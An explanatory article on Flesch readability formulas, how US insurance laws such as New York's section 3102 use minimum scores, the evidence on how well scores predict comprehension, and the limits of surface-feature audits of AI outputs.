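# Readability Formulas in Law and Surface-Feature Audits of AI Outputs

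## What does a readability formula measure?

A readability formula is an equation that estimates how hard a text is to read from countable features, usually the length of its sentences and words. American educators devised the first ones in the 1920s to match schoolbooks to pupils. DuBay (2004), in *The Principles of Readability*, counts some 200 formulas by the 1980s and over a thousand studies of them. By then their use had spread from schools to newspapers, the armed forces and health care. Since the 1970s, many US states have also written them into law, for example by requiring insurance policies to reach a set score. According to Ehara (2026), in *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts*, the formulas increasingly serve as automatic signals for judging text written or simplified by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

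### Three meanings of "readable"

People call a text readable in at least three senses. It may look easy: someone who goes through it judges it to be simple. It may go quickly, so that readers reach the end without slowing down or turning back. Or readers may understand it, which asks for more. Comprehension means what a reader can correctly answer, decide or do after reading, and a policyholder who sails through the flood clause and still believes that it covers a burst pipe has not comprehended it. (Legibility, as DuBay points out, is something else again: it concerns typeface and layout.)

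Researchers use ratings to measure how easy a text seems, reading times or eye tracking to measure how fast people read it, and questions to measure what they understood. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) describes human judgements as the gold standard for evaluating readability, but a panel's ratings of ease are evidence only of how easy the text seems.

A heading can score better on readability formulas and be easier to read, yet be harder to understand. In UXmatters' *Readability formulas 7 reasons to avoid them and what to do instead* (2019), Ginny Redish, a specialist in usable documents, describes testing a revised apartment lease with tenants who had low incomes and read poorly. The revision had changed the heading "Security Deposit" to "Promise Money". All the formulas gave the new heading a better score, and the tenants read it more easily, but they had no idea what it meant, and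 it agitated them. They had to sound out "Security Deposit", but then they knew exactly what it was, because you always have to pay one. This is an anecdote about a few people and one heading, though it is hard to argue with.

Changes in a formula's score also tend to be poor predictors of changes in reading speed. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, tracked the eye movements of 638 adults as they read 162 paragraphs from *Guardian* news articles, each available in its original form and in a version simplified by experienced language teachers. Native speakers looked at each word for about 12 milliseconds less in the simplified versions, and non-native speakers for about 32 milliseconds less. The team then checked whether the change in a formula's score between the two versions of a paragraph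 predicted the gain in reading ease. Correlations for the traditional formulas, including the two best-known ones, tended to be low and often were not statistically significant. Word length, word frequency and the predictability of each word in its context generally did better. This is a demanding test, because two versions of one news paragraph differ far less than a comic and a tax code do.

### The two Flesch equations

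Both of the best-known readability formulas carry the name of Rudolf Flesch, an advocate of plain English, and Microsoft Word reports either one, as Giles (2026) notes in *The Error of Using Readability Formulas for Research and Practice*. Flesch published the original in *A new readability yardstick* (1948). He fitted it to children's results on school reading tests because he had no comparable data for adults. In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) recalculated it for the US Navy from tests on enlisted personnel, so that its result is a school grade.

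Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A higher Reading Ease means an easier text, and a higher grade level means a harder one. Most prose scores between 0 and 100 on Reading Ease, though the formula can produce scores outside that range. In *How to Write Plain English*, Flesch gives average scores of 92 for comics, 52 for *Time*, 10 for a standard car insurance policy and minus 6 for the US tax code.

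A 100-word passage with 5 sentences and 150 syllables averages 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word. Its Reading Ease score is 206.835 − (1.015 × 20) − (84.6 × 1.5) = 59.6. Its grade level is (0.39 × 20) + (11.8 × 1.5) − 15.59 = 9.9, the level of a pupil finishing ninth grade. Flesch set the minimum for plain English at 60, which he described as about 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word. The passage matches that description but scores about 0.4 points below 60. An insurance policy with the same score would fail a legal minimum of 60, even though the difference would hardly matter to an editor.

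Reading Ease gives relatively more weight to long words and the grade level gives relatively more to long sentences, so the two can disagree about which of two texts is harder. For example, another 100-word passage, with 4 sentences and 142 syllables, has a Reading Ease of 61.3, a little easier than the first passage, but a grade level of 10.9, a full grade harder.

Counting syllables and sentences requires rules. Flesch told his readers to skip headings, treat a figure such as "$15" as one syllable, and count a sentence that runs on through a numbered list as a single sentence. Software does not always follow him. According to UXmatters, programs differ on whether "2019" has one syllable or four and on whether a semicolon ends a sentence. In its example, an official list of requirements for importing zoo animals scored poorly in Microsoft Word, then very well after someone put a full stop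 after each item.

### What the score leaves out

Both equations use only the numbers of words, sentences and syllables, so an edit that keeps those counts the same doesn't change the score. One of Flesch's examples, "John has a profound affection for Mary", scores 67. The scrambled version "Mary profound for a John affection has" and the negated version "John has no profound affection for Mary" get the same score.

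The 100-word passage behaves in the same way:

| Version of the passage | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Reading Ease | Grade level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 100 | 5 | 150 | 59.6 | 9.9 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 100 | 5 | 150 | 59.6 | 9.9 |
| One "not" added | 101 | 5 | 151 | 59.9 | 9.9 |
| Each sentence cut in two, no words changed | 100 | 10 | 150 | 69.8 | 6.0 |

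Adding "not" can turn a promise to pay into a refusal. Here it also makes the passage score as very slightly easier on Reading Ease, because a one-syllable word lowers the average number of syllables per word.

Readability formulas ignore word meaning as well as word order. "I wave my hand" and "I waive my rights", a pair from UXmatters, get the same score, although far more people know the word "wave". The formulas also ignore what language a text is in, so an online calculator put a German poem by Goethe at grade 4.1, as Language Log's *Another dumb Flesch-Kincaid exercise* reports. More complex scoring systems can also largely ignore word order. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020), shuffling all the words of an essay changed the mark from one neural essay-scoring system by about 7% and from another by about 1%. Those systems are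 old by the standards of the field, but they used far more information than two ratios.

### Proxies and validity

A surface feature is a property of a text that one can count without understanding the text. It is useful as a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of one that is harder to measure. *A large-scaled corpus for assessing text readability* identifies two proxies in the Flesch formulas: word length for the sophistication of the vocabulary, and sentence length for the complexity of the syntax. Flesch explained both psychologically. He thought that readers hold the ideas of a sentence in suspense until the full stop, so a longer sentence gives them more to hold, and that long words tend to have prefixes and suffixes that take more mental work.

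Long, rare words plausibly make a text harder to read, but word length and rarity are only loose proxies for difficulty. Anderson and Davison's *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas* (1986) cites an estimate that about 139,000 of the roughly 240,000 words in printed school English are transparent compounds or derivatives, which a child can work out from their parts. "Unladylike" and "helplessness," for example, are long and rare but easy, while "tort" is short but hard. Anderson and Davison argue that long words in themselves cause little difficulty for most readers past the early grades, though poor decoders do struggle with them.

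Subject matter also affects the score. Ehara estimated the topics of one half of a document from its content words and used them to predict the grade level of the other half. The predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.78 in a standard collection of American texts and at 0.88 in a British one. On the American texts, topic added almost nothing once he had allowed for genre and average syllable count, so much of the link seems to be that texts on some subjects use longer words. Ehara cautions that this does not make the score worthless, since the vocabulary of a subject may be part of what makes it difficult. But an insurer's policy and its advertisement start with different scores because of their subjects, however well each is written. The eye-tracking results also suggest an effect of subject matter, since most of the formulas looked better when Gruteke Klein and colleagues stopped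 controlling for what the texts were about.

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure, so the same score can be quite valid for one purpose and have very little validity for another. Reading Ease is a sound summary of word and sentence length, and it may be a fair way to sort a library into easier and harder shelves. A regulator who takes a score of 60 to mean that policyholders know what their policy excludes is relying on it for much more. *Readability of U.S. food handler training materials* applied formulas to food-safety guides without having any workers read them, and it makes claims only about the texts, though few users of the scores are so strict.

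### Surface-feature audits of AI

The same question of validity arises when people check AI outputs. A surface-feature audit, such as a readability check, judges outputs by their surface features instead of by their effect on users. For example, a hospital might accept a chatbot's explanations of discharge instructions if they score at a sixth-grade level or below. Developers already use readability scores in much this way. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), a survey, notes that Flesch-Kincaid is often used to evaluate systems that simplify text, and warns that it can mislead.

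Some audits look for a required disclaimer. A company might require every health answer to include the words "consult a doctor" and search for them. The search would also match "There is no need to consult a doctor", because it ignores negation. Other audits check style. An auditor who wants a model to be candid about its uncertainty might count words such as "may" and "perhaps", and would then pass an answer that hedges about the weather but states a doubtful drug dose as certain.

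These checks are easy to run, and they catch some failures. An answer with no disclaimer, for example, has certainly failed to warn anyone. But the presence of a feature doesn't show that it had the intended effect on the reader.

### When the score becomes a target

That inference becomes less reliable once somebody has a reason to produce the feature. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when people start aiming at a measure, it tends to stop being a good measure. In texts written without a formula in mind, short sentences tend to occur alongside other things that careful writers do, such as putting points in a sensible order and leaving out what the reader does not need, so the score indirectly reflects some of those things too. A drafter who must reach a score of 60 can shorten the sentences without doing the rest. In the table above, adding five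 full stops without changing any words raises Reading Ease by ten points and lowers the grade level by nearly four.

Writing to the formula means changing a text to raise its score rather than to make it clearer. Kincaid and colleagues observed in 1975 that an editor can easily cut sentences in two, while word length is much harder to manipulate mechanically. This was an argument for leaving sentence length out, but they kept it because it made predictions noticeably better on their passages. A more accurate formula can therefore also be easier to cheat. *Why Readability Formulas Fail* (Bruce, Rubin and Starr, 1981) made it a condition of using any formula that the text be "honestly written", meaning written to communicate something and not to satisfy the formula. Flesch had given nearly the opposite advice, telling writers whose work was too hard for its audience to shorten the words and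 sentences "until you get the score you want".

The two sides disagree about whether long sentences make a text hard to read. Flesch thought they do, in which case a writer who shortens sentences only to improve the score still helps readers. Anderson and Davison argue that the formulas measure features that at best correlate with difficulty, so shortening sentences does not address its cause.

Three claims are in play here, and defenders and critics of the formulas often slide from one to another.

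A readability formula predicts comprehension if, across a range of existing texts, readers better understand the ones with better scores. Researchers test this by scoring many texts, questioning readers about them and checking how closely the scores correlate with the readers' results. A formula can pass this test without anyone knowing why it works.

Testing whether raising a text's readability score causes readers to understand it better requires two versions with the same content but different scores, each read by a comparable group. Correlations across a library of texts cannot establish this causal effect.

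Robustness is the claim that the score still separates clear texts from unclear ones after a law, an employer or a training procedure starts to reward it. The evidence has to come from texts produced under that pressure, such as policies that insurers drafted to meet a statute or answers from a model that its developers trained towards a score. A score can predict clarity in texts written without that pressure and still not be robust, which is the case Goodhart's law describes. Causation can also hold only up to a point. Cutting a sixty-word sentence to thirty words may well help the reader, but cutting a ten-word sentence to five may only remove a word like "because" that shows how the ideas connect.

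## What do readability laws require, and how is a pass computed?

Section 3102 of New York's Insurance Law bars insurers from issuing certain policies in the state unless the text scores at least 45 on the Flesch Reading Ease test. The section covers most of the insurance that people buy for themselves: life and health policies, homeowners' policies on buildings of up to four dwellings, and policies on cars driven mainly for private purposes. The New York State Senate's *Requirements for the use of readable and understandable insurance policies* (2014), the law's official text, explains in detail how to calculate the score, including what counts as a word.

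### How an insurer computes the score

For a policy of up to 10,000 words, the insurer analyses the whole text and applies Flesch's equation unchanged. The legislature added definitions because two people will reach the same score only if they count the same way.

A contraction, a hyphenated word or a number counts as one word, so "non-owner-occupied" is one word of six syllables. Syllable counts follow an accepted dictionary, and where it gives two equally acceptable pronunciations, the insurer may use the shorter one. A sentence is any run of words that ends in a full stop, a semicolon or a colon, apart from headings and captions.

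The definition of a sentence can change a score a great deal. For example, an invented exclusion clause might read, "This policy does not cover damage to the property caused by: wear or corrosion; cracking or bulging of foundations; or neglect by any insured person." This is one sentence under Flesch's own rule for lists and four under New York's rule.

| Counting rule | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Reading Ease |
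|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch's own | 25 | 1 | 41 | 42.7 |
| New York's | 25 | 4 | 41 | 61.7 |
| New York's, if the policy defines "property" and "insured" | 23 | 4 | 36 | 68.6 |

The clause fails by Flesch's count and passes easily by New York's. Insurance policies contain many lists like this one, so a score of 45 is easier to reach by New York's method than by Flesch's, and drafters can raise a score with little effort by changing commas to semicolons.

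For a policy of more than 10,000 words, the insurer may analyse samples instead of the full text. New York's wording, "two hundred word samples per page", could mean samples of 200 words or two samples of 100. The New Hampshire General Court's *Minimum Policy Language Simplification Standards*, which contains almost the same rules, has "two 200 word samples per page". The Florida Senate's *Readable language in insurance policies* (2023) and the North Dakota statute that FindLaw (2024) reproduces have the same wording, so New York's text is probably missing a "two".

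Even with sampling, much of a policy may have to be scored. *Don't Tell Me to Read My Policy* (Bach, Cude and colleagues, 2025), a set of documents from consumer representatives, describes a 69-page homeowners' policy from Ohio that contains 47,007 words. Two 200-word samples from every page would total 27,600 words, or 59% of the policy.

### What the insurer may leave out

Before counting, the insurer removes everything that the law does not treat as text. Some of this is unobjectionable, such as its own name and address, the title of the policy, the table of contents, captions, schedules and tables. But it may also leave out some of the hardest language in the document:

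- wording that it drafted to comply with a state or federal law, regulation or agency interpretation
- wording that a collective bargaining agreement requires
- medical terminology
- any word that the policy itself defines

The insurer must identify the wording that it has left out on these grounds and certify in writing that the exemption applies.

Each exemption has a reasonable justification. An insurer has no choice about wording that a regulator dictates and little choice about the name of a disease, so it seems unfair to mark the policy down for either. Defined words are presumably exempt because readers can look them up, though this may be hard in practice. Brendan Bridgeland, one of the consumer representatives, went through a 91-page California policy for Bach and colleagues and found the definition of "dwelling" on page 16. An amendment on page 82 replaces that definition, with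 no page reference to connect the two.

New York's score therefore covers only the part of the policy that the insurer was free to word. That is a reasonable way to judge the drafter, but the policyholder has to read the whole policy.

### Certificates, exceptions and translations

An officer of the insurer certifies either that the policy scores at least 45 or that it falls short but should be approved anyway. No official has to compute the score, though the superintendent, the state's insurance regulator, may ask for more information to check the certificate. The insurer also decides whether to score application forms, and any riders or endorsements that add to or amend the policy, separately or as part of it. This choice can matter because a dense two-page rider hardly changes the score of a long, easy policy.

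The superintendent may accept a lower score, in his or her "sole discretion", if the policy is still readable and understandable, if the nature of the policy warrants it, or if the low score comes from wording that state law requires. With the first exception, legislators conceded that a clear text can fail the formula, but they made no matching provision for an obscure text that passes. The superintendent cannot demand a higher score, but every policy must also be "written in a clear and coherent manner", and a regulator could presumably refuse one that is not.

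Translations need a separate rule, because a Reading Ease score means little outside English. In New York, a translated policy meets the minimum score of 45 if the insurer certifies that it was translated from an English policy that does. The translation must still be written clearly, but nobody has to measure its readability. Florida Senate legislation is looser, since the same certificate satisfies every readability requirement in the section. According to *Readability Requirements* (2025), a state-by-state chart from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, Indiana insurers must instead certify that a foreign-language policy would pass if translated into English.

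### Duties beside the score

Much of section 3102 sets requirements that the formula doesn't measure. Insurers must use words with common, everyday meanings wherever practicable. They must print the policy in at least ten-point type, with extra space between the lines, adequate margins and enough contrast between ink and paper. They must arrange the sections in a meaningful order and give each a conspicuous title. A policy of more than three pages or 3,000 words also needs a table of contents or an index, which helps policyholders find provisions such as the flood exclusion.

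The countable duties are also conditions for an exemption. The superintendent may approve a policy that departs from other laws on what policies must contain if it protects policyholders at least as well. The policy must meet the minimum score and the rules on type, captions, contents, margins and ink. The section requires clear writing and everyday words too, but they are not listed as conditions for the exemption.

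### Minimum scores in other states

The rules in New York, New Hampshire, Florida and North Dakota are so alike that they almost certainly share a source. *The Rise of Plain Language Laws* (Blasie, 2022) recounts that in 1978 the NAIC proposed a model act for life and health policies with a minimum score of 40, and that many state legislatures then passed insurance laws. The states kept most of the method but varied the minimum score.

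Forty is still the most common minimum. New Hampshire, Oklahoma and Hawaii all use it. Connecticut, Florida and Michigan, like New York, require 45, while Maine, Massachusetts and North Carolina require 50. In Colorado, car and health policies must score at least 50 or be written at or below a tenth-grade level, but policies that supplement Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, need only 40. The chart also lists nine states with no provision, including Illinois and Washington. California requires insurers to file a Flesch score with individual disability policies, but the chart gives no minimum for it.

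States also differ in how they connect the score to plain language. Under the Texas statute in Public.Law's *Plain Language Required*, a health plan document is in plain language if it reaches the insurance commissioner's minimum score, which the NAIC chart gives as 40 for employer health plans. The Hawaii State Legislature's *General readability requirements* says the text must be in plain language and must also score at least 40. A Hawaii regulator could therefore, in principle, reject a muddled policy that scored 41, while a Texas regulator would need grounds other than plain language.

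Most people find a school grade easier to interpret than a score of 40 or 50. Because the two Flesch equations use the same counts, one can eliminate syllables and write the grade level in terms of the other two quantities:

Grade level ≈ 13.26 − 0.1395 × Reading Ease + 0.2484 × (words ÷ sentences)

So a given Reading Ease corresponds to a range of grades, and the grade rises with sentence length.

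| Minimum Reading Ease | Some states that use it | Grade at 15 words per sentence | Grade at 20 | Grade at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | New Hampshire, Oklahoma, Hawaii | 11.4 | 12.6 | 13.9 |
| 45 | New York, Florida | 10.7 | 12.0 | 13.2 |
| 50 | Maine, Massachusetts | 10.0 | 11.3 | 12.5 |

A policy that barely passes is therefore written at the level of the last years of high school or the start of college. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC Takes on Readability of Insurance Policies* similarly equates a score of 50 with tenth grade and a score of 40 with thirteenth. It also quotes John Aloysius Cogan Jr., a lawyer for Rhode Island's health insurance commissioner, who testified that most states had set their requirement well above the reading level of the average American adult. Colorado's two limits, a score of 50 and tenth grade, are equivalent only when sentences average about 15 words. When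 sentences are longer, the grade limit is stricter.

Rhode Island sets a much lower grade limit for health policies, which must not exceed an eighth-grade level on Flesch-Kincaid. Under a state bulletin, this means a score of no more than 8.9. At 20 words per sentence, a score of 8.9 corresponds to a Reading Ease of about 67.

Bach and colleagues reproduce slides by Brenda Cude, a consumer economist who represents consumers at the NAIC. One example in the slides is a passage from a homeowners' policy that introduces the excluded causes of loss and rules out cover whatever else was "contributing concurrently or in any sequence to the loss". It scores 45, or grade 11.2, and so would just pass in New York. Cude's plainer version scores 61, or grade 8.6. She has urged the NAIC to adopt an eighth-grade standard in its model laws as it reopens them.

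### Blasie's survey of 776 laws

Michael Blasie, a law professor, searched the statutes, regulations and court rules of every state, the District of Columbia and the federal government for terms such as "plain language", "readability" and "Flesch". He found 776 plain language laws. The largest earlier count, from 1992, listed 89. He acknowledges that his search terms missed some laws, since he had to add several older federal ones by hand. About three-quarters of the laws apply to documents from private businesses and individuals. Insurance is the largest subject, with 212 laws in 46 states and the District of Columbia.

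Blasie sorts the laws by the standard a document must meet. Under an objective standard, which he calls a readability standard, a document passes by reaching a computed score or count. A descriptive standard sets a test in words, with no score. Minnesota, for instance, requires agricultural contracts to be understandable to a person of average intelligence, education and experience in the industry. A features standard lists things drafters must do or avoid. New Jersey's consumer contract law, for example, lists double negatives and "exceptions to exceptions". Hybrid standards combine a formula with a list of features or offer a choice between them. Authorizing laws contain no standard and direct someone else, usually a government agency, to write one.

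| Type of law | Insurance laws | All subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 57 | 71 |
| Descriptive | 91 | 696 |
| Hybrid | 42 | 48 |
| Features | 8 | 41 |
| Authorizing | 14 | 16 |

(The right-hand column counts a law more than once if it falls under several subjects.)

Readability formulas appear mostly in insurance laws. An objective or hybrid standard appears in 47% of the insurance laws but in only about 3% of the entries on all other subjects, which nearly always rely on words such as "plain" or "understandable". Of the laws with a formula, just over half set the minimum score at 40. The highest minimum is 70, which South Carolina requires for the notices and forms that health insurers use when an outside body reviews their decisions.

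Some hybrid laws set precise limits. In Texas, a prepaid funeral contract that departs from the state's model form must score at least 47 on Reading Ease and read at or below an eleventh-grade level. Its sentences may average no more than 19 words, and no more than 21% of them may be in the passive voice.

The number of laws has kept growing. Cude's slides, which draw on Blasie's work, give a figure of 240 insurance laws for 2023. The blog of WordRake, which sells editing software, puts the total for all subjects at 998, but it is weaker evidence than Blasie's own count.

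### Connecticut's own test

Connecticut went further than most states and wrote its own test for consumer contracts. The Connecticut General Assembly passed the law in 1979. It applies to home leases and to loans, purchases and personal property leases of up to $25,000, and it excludes insurance policies, which have their own statute. A business can comply in either of two ways. It can "substantially" meet nine tests in words, such as using short sentences, everyday words and active verbs. Or it can fully meet eleven alternative tests, which the law calls objective and most of which consist of numbers:

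- Sentences average fewer than 22 words, and none exceeds 50.
- Paragraphs average fewer than 75 words, and none exceeds 150.
- Words average fewer than 1.55 syllables.
- Type is at least eight points in size, and lines average no more than 65 characters.

The remaining tests cover blank space, captions and the use of personal pronouns or the parties' names.

A contract exactly at Connecticut's limits for average sentence length and syllables per word would have a Reading Ease of 53.4 and a grade level of 11.3, so Connecticut is stricter here than any of the usual insurance minimums. Reading Ease combines sentence length and word length into one score, so very short sentences can make up for long words. Connecticut limits each separately. It also caps every sentence at 50 words, so a drafter can't offset one very long sentence with many short ones.

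Connecticut also defines a sentence more strictly. It must express a complete thought, contain a subject and a verb, and end with a full stop. An item in a list may end with a semicolon, but it counts as a sentence only if it would be one by itself. The exclusion clause above is four sentences in New York but one in Connecticut, because "wear or corrosion" has no verb. Although both states use the terms "word", "sentence" and "syllable", their numbers are not directly comparable.

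A business that breaks the Connecticut law owes the consumer $100, plus up to $100 in attorney's fees at the court's discretion. Consumers cannot bring class actions, and the contract remains enforceable. A business that tried in good faith to meet the tests stated in words owes nothing even if it failed, but the law has no such defence for the numerical tests. This seems fair, since a business can check its sentence lengths before anyone signs but can't know in advance whether a judge will find its contract "clear and coherent".

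### Why legislators chose formulas

Formulas are attractive because the alternatives are harder to apply. Several federal laws of the 1970s required pension and warranty documents to be understandable to the average reader, but Blasie notes that none of them explained how to meet that standard. Drafters had to guess, and an official who thought a document was unclear had only an opinion against the company's. A reader test, in which members of the intended audience read the document and answer questions about it, would give better evidence, but somebody has to recruit the readers and write the questions, and a second group may give a different result.

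A formula is much cheaper. One clerk can score a policy, and a computer can do it almost for free. New York reduces the public cost further by having insurers do the counting and certify the result, so the state only has to check the certificates it doubts. The US Navy wanted its grade-level formula for making technical manuals easier to understand. School grades suited this purpose because an editor could compare a manual's grade with the reading grade of the sailors who had to use it.

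Uniformity matters especially to insurers. Blasie explains that many rely on templates that a national organisation writes for the whole country instead of drafting their own policies. A rider can add a clause for one state, but it cannot make a policy pass when the entire text is tested, so a national template may have to satisfy the strictest state. A drafter can work out which state that is if the standards are numerical, even though the counting rules may complicate the comparison, but nobody could do so with fifty versions of "clear and understandable".

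A score also makes a rule easier to enforce. A regulator can reject a policy that scores 44 without arguing about style, and an insurer whose policy scores 46 knows it has met this part of the law. Businesses don't always welcome that certainty. In Michigan, they blocked plain language bills for thirteen years, even though the sponsors tried different kinds of standard to win them over.

Critics of formulas can reply that an enforceable rule is of little use unless somebody enforces it. Blasie left enforcement and penalties out of his survey, and in 2024 Cude was still urging the NAIC to ask the states how they enforced their laws. So it is safer to say that formulas make enforcement possible than that regulators have enforced the laws.

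The case for requiring a minimum Flesch Reading Ease score depends on evidence that the scores are related to what readers understand, because a law that capped the number of times the letter "e" could appear on a page would be just as inexpensive, uniform and enforceable.

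## How well do the scores predict what readers understand?

The fairest test of a readability formula uses texts that people wrote for some other purpose and scored only afterwards, because nobody had a reason to aim for a good score. Anderson and Davison describe a 1928 formula that Vogel and Washburne built from 700 books that 37,000 children said they had liked. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the average reading-test scores of the children who liked each book. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent relationship and 1 means that two quantities rise in exact step, so 0.85 is high. But liking a book is not the same as understanding it, and later researchers tested readers on the texts themselves, as the US Navy did in 1975 for the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level.

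### How the Navy fitted its formula

Kincaid and colleagues took 18 passages, averaging 170 words, from the manuals that sailors study for their jobs, on subjects such as welding, fog and when to salute. They had started with 23 passages but dropped five that proved too easy or too hard for a class of psychology students. The readers were 531 enlisted personnel at four technical schools, most of them recent high school graduates with less than six months' service. Their average score on the Navy's classification test was 54.7, against 54.3 for all enlisted personnel, so they were a fair sample of the people who would use the manuals.

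Each sailor took a standard reading test, which gave their reading ability as a school grade, and then cloze tests on nine of the passages. In a cloze test, readers fill in words deleted at regular intervals, here every fifth word. Only the original word, or a small misspelling of it, counted as correct.

The team then assigned each passage the reading grade at which half the sailors scored at least 35% on the cloze test. If half of those who read at a ninth-grade level scored at least 35%, it was a ninth-grade passage. That threshold is stricter than it sounds, because guessing the exact word is hard, and earlier research had found 35 to 40% on a cloze test comparable to 75% on multiple-choice questions. But under this definition, about half of ninth-grade readers score below 35% on a ninth-grade text. A text's grade therefore doesn't guarantee that readers at that level will understand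 it, though people tend to assume it does.

The last step was a regression, which chooses the constants in an equation so that its predictions come as close as possible to the measured values. It produced the 0.39, 11.8 and −15.59 in the grade-level equation. A regression can be run without a theory of why long sentences go with low cloze scores, and any other countable feature that happened to vary with those scores could be given a weight in the same way.

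### How close the predictions come

The fitted formula does well on some of the Navy's passages and badly on others.

| Passage | Grade measured from sailors | Grade predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Personal appearance of petty officers | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Preheating metal for welding | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| When to salute | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| Uniforms of the day | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| How fibre rope is constructed | 16.1 | 11.8 |

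Across all 18 passages, the predicted and measured grades correlate at 0.75. The predictions are off by 2.1 grades on average, and only five fall within one grade of the measured value, although Kincaid and colleagues describe formulas as accurate to within one grade. The team fitted the equation to these same passages, and an equation normally does somewhat worse on new texts.

Sailors probably found the passage on saluting easy because they already knew when to salute. Across the whole set of passages, the existing formulas gave an average grade of 12.1, but the sailors' results gave 10.9. Kincaid and colleagues suggest that the sailors scored better because they were familiar with Navy vocabulary and content. A grade therefore depends on the readers as well as the text, and an insurer who applies the Navy's equation to a homeowners' policy is relying on results from sailors who were reading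 about the Navy.

Psychologists call the correlation between a score and the thing it should predict a validity coefficient. Kincaid and colleagues quote a coefficient of about 0.70 for readability formulas, based on schoolchildren's reading test results, and they expected a lower one for enlisted personnel reading technical material. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variance that the formula accounts for, here about half (0.49). The rest comes from what the formula leaves out and from errors in the test itself.

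Saying that a formula explains "half the variance" makes it sound more precise than it is. When the correlation is 0.70, the typical prediction error is √(1 − 0.49), or 71%, of the error from guessing the average every time, a reduction of less than a third. The formula is better at ranking texts. If scores and comprehension both follow bell curves, a formula with a correlation of 0.70 puts two randomly chosen texts in the right order about three times in four, compared with half the time by chance.

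### Objections to the early evidence

Most insurance laws use Flesch Reading Ease, which was fitted to a weaker benchmark than the Navy's. Flesch used the McCall-Crabbs Standard Test Lessons in Reading, a set of short school passages with questions. Bruce and colleagues object that McCall and Crabbs intended the lessons only as practice exercises, never as a measure of comprehension or text difficulty. Many later formulas inherited the problem because their designers checked them only against earlier formulas, and agreement between two formulas is weak evidence that either predicts what readers understand.

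This objection doesn't apply to the Navy's formula, because Kincaid and colleagues collected their own cloze test results, but cloze tests have critics too. Anderson and Davison think that the comprehension tests behind the formulas are among the least sensitive to specific features of language. A reader can often restore a missing "the" or "of" without following the argument. In *Does One Size Fit All?*, Mesmer, Hiebert and colleagues (2021) give a reasonable reply from the reading researcher Bormuth. Scores on ordinary comprehension questions depend partly on which questions the examiner chose and how they worded them. A cloze test that deletes every fifth word leaves the examiner no such choice, so differences in the results come from the passages.

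In 1976 George Klare, a leading authority on readability, reviewed studies that had compared formulas with how readers actually performed. Bruce and colleagues report that 39 of the 65 studies found a positive correlation. Some of the 65 measured reading speed, however, and only half of those that measured comprehension found a positive correlation. Klare also noted that journals are more likely to publish positive results, so the real share may be lower. The tally is crude, because it counts a small study that missed a real relationship as evidence against the formulas and doesn't show how strong the relationships were. Even so, a regulator who knew of it in 1978, when the model insurance act appeared, could hardly have called the matter settled.

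Bruce and colleagues also cite a 1957 study by Lockman, who computed Reading Ease for nine sets of instructions for psychological tests and asked 171 naval cadets to rate how understandable each set was. The two rankings correlated at −0.65, so the cadets tended to find the instructions clearer when the formula scored them as harder. This evidence is not strong, because the cadets gave opinions and did not have to answer questions about the instructions, and with only nine texts a correlation of that size falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

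### Why wide ranges flatter a formula

The best evidence for the formulas comes from studies that cover a very wide range of texts. Mesmer and colleagues reanalysed 330 passages that Bormuth had published in 1969, ranging from schoolbooks for the first grades to university texts, in subjects from literature to physics. About 2,600 pupils in grades 4 to 12 had completed cloze tests on them. Average word length rose with each grade band. Word length and grade band together accounted for 60% of the variance in the passages' average cloze scores, and word frequency and grade band for 58%. Results like these are far better than chance and good enough for sorting a library's books by difficulty, although some of that 60% is due to grade band alone.

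Sentence length was a less dependable predictor. Its relationship with comprehension varied with the grade and subject of the text, and sentences in mathematics books did not get longer in higher grades. Yet each Flesch formula gives sentence length a fixed weight in every kind of document.

Anderson and Davison explain why results from a wide range of texts are less informative than they seem. A formula needs only modest accuracy to distinguish a first-grade primer from a physics textbook, but seventh-grade teachers don't have to choose between those. In 1966, Bormuth found that features of the text accounted for 80 to 85% of the variance. When Rodriguez and Hansen repeated the study in 1975 with seventh-grade pupils and texts suitable for them, the figure was only 20 to 40%. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the formula was less accurate in the narrower study. An error of two grades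 is small when the texts range from grade 1 to university, but when they all lie within two or three grades of one another, it is as large as the differences the user is trying to detect.

Insurance policies lie in a narrow range of this kind, and the laws set their limits around the end of high school, where the evidence from schools that scores predict comprehension is weakest. In the Bormuth passages, average comprehension differed significantly between every pair of grade bands except grades 10 to 12 and university. Mesmer and colleagues also cite a 2012 comparison of seven difficulty-scoring systems, most of which worked best on texts for grades 3 to 5 and became steadily less accurate in middle and high school. The Bormuth readers were still at school, so their results may not hold for adults.

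Averaging over readers also makes the formulas look more accurate. Most validation studies compare a formula's scores with the average result of a whole grade, which hides differences between individuals. In Anderson and Davison's example, a group of pupils whose reading levels run from second to sixth grade averages fourth grade, but a fourth-grade book will not suit all of them. Anderson and Davison would not be surprised if the best formulas explained only 10% of the variance in individual readers' scores. That figure is a guess, since nobody had done the analysis when they wrote. It is hard to dispute, though, that the formulas predict individual results less well than averages, and this matters for insurance because each policyholder reads the policy individually.

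### What eye movements add

Newer studies can avoid part of the range problem by comparing two versions of the same text. *Surprisal Takes It All* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) did this with 360 native English speakers, and the team's larger 2026 study added non-native speakers. Teachers simplified the news paragraphs by judgement, not to a formula, so the scores still did not guide the writing. The researchers measured the gain in reading ease by how long readers looked at each word, how many words they skipped and how often their eyes jumped back.

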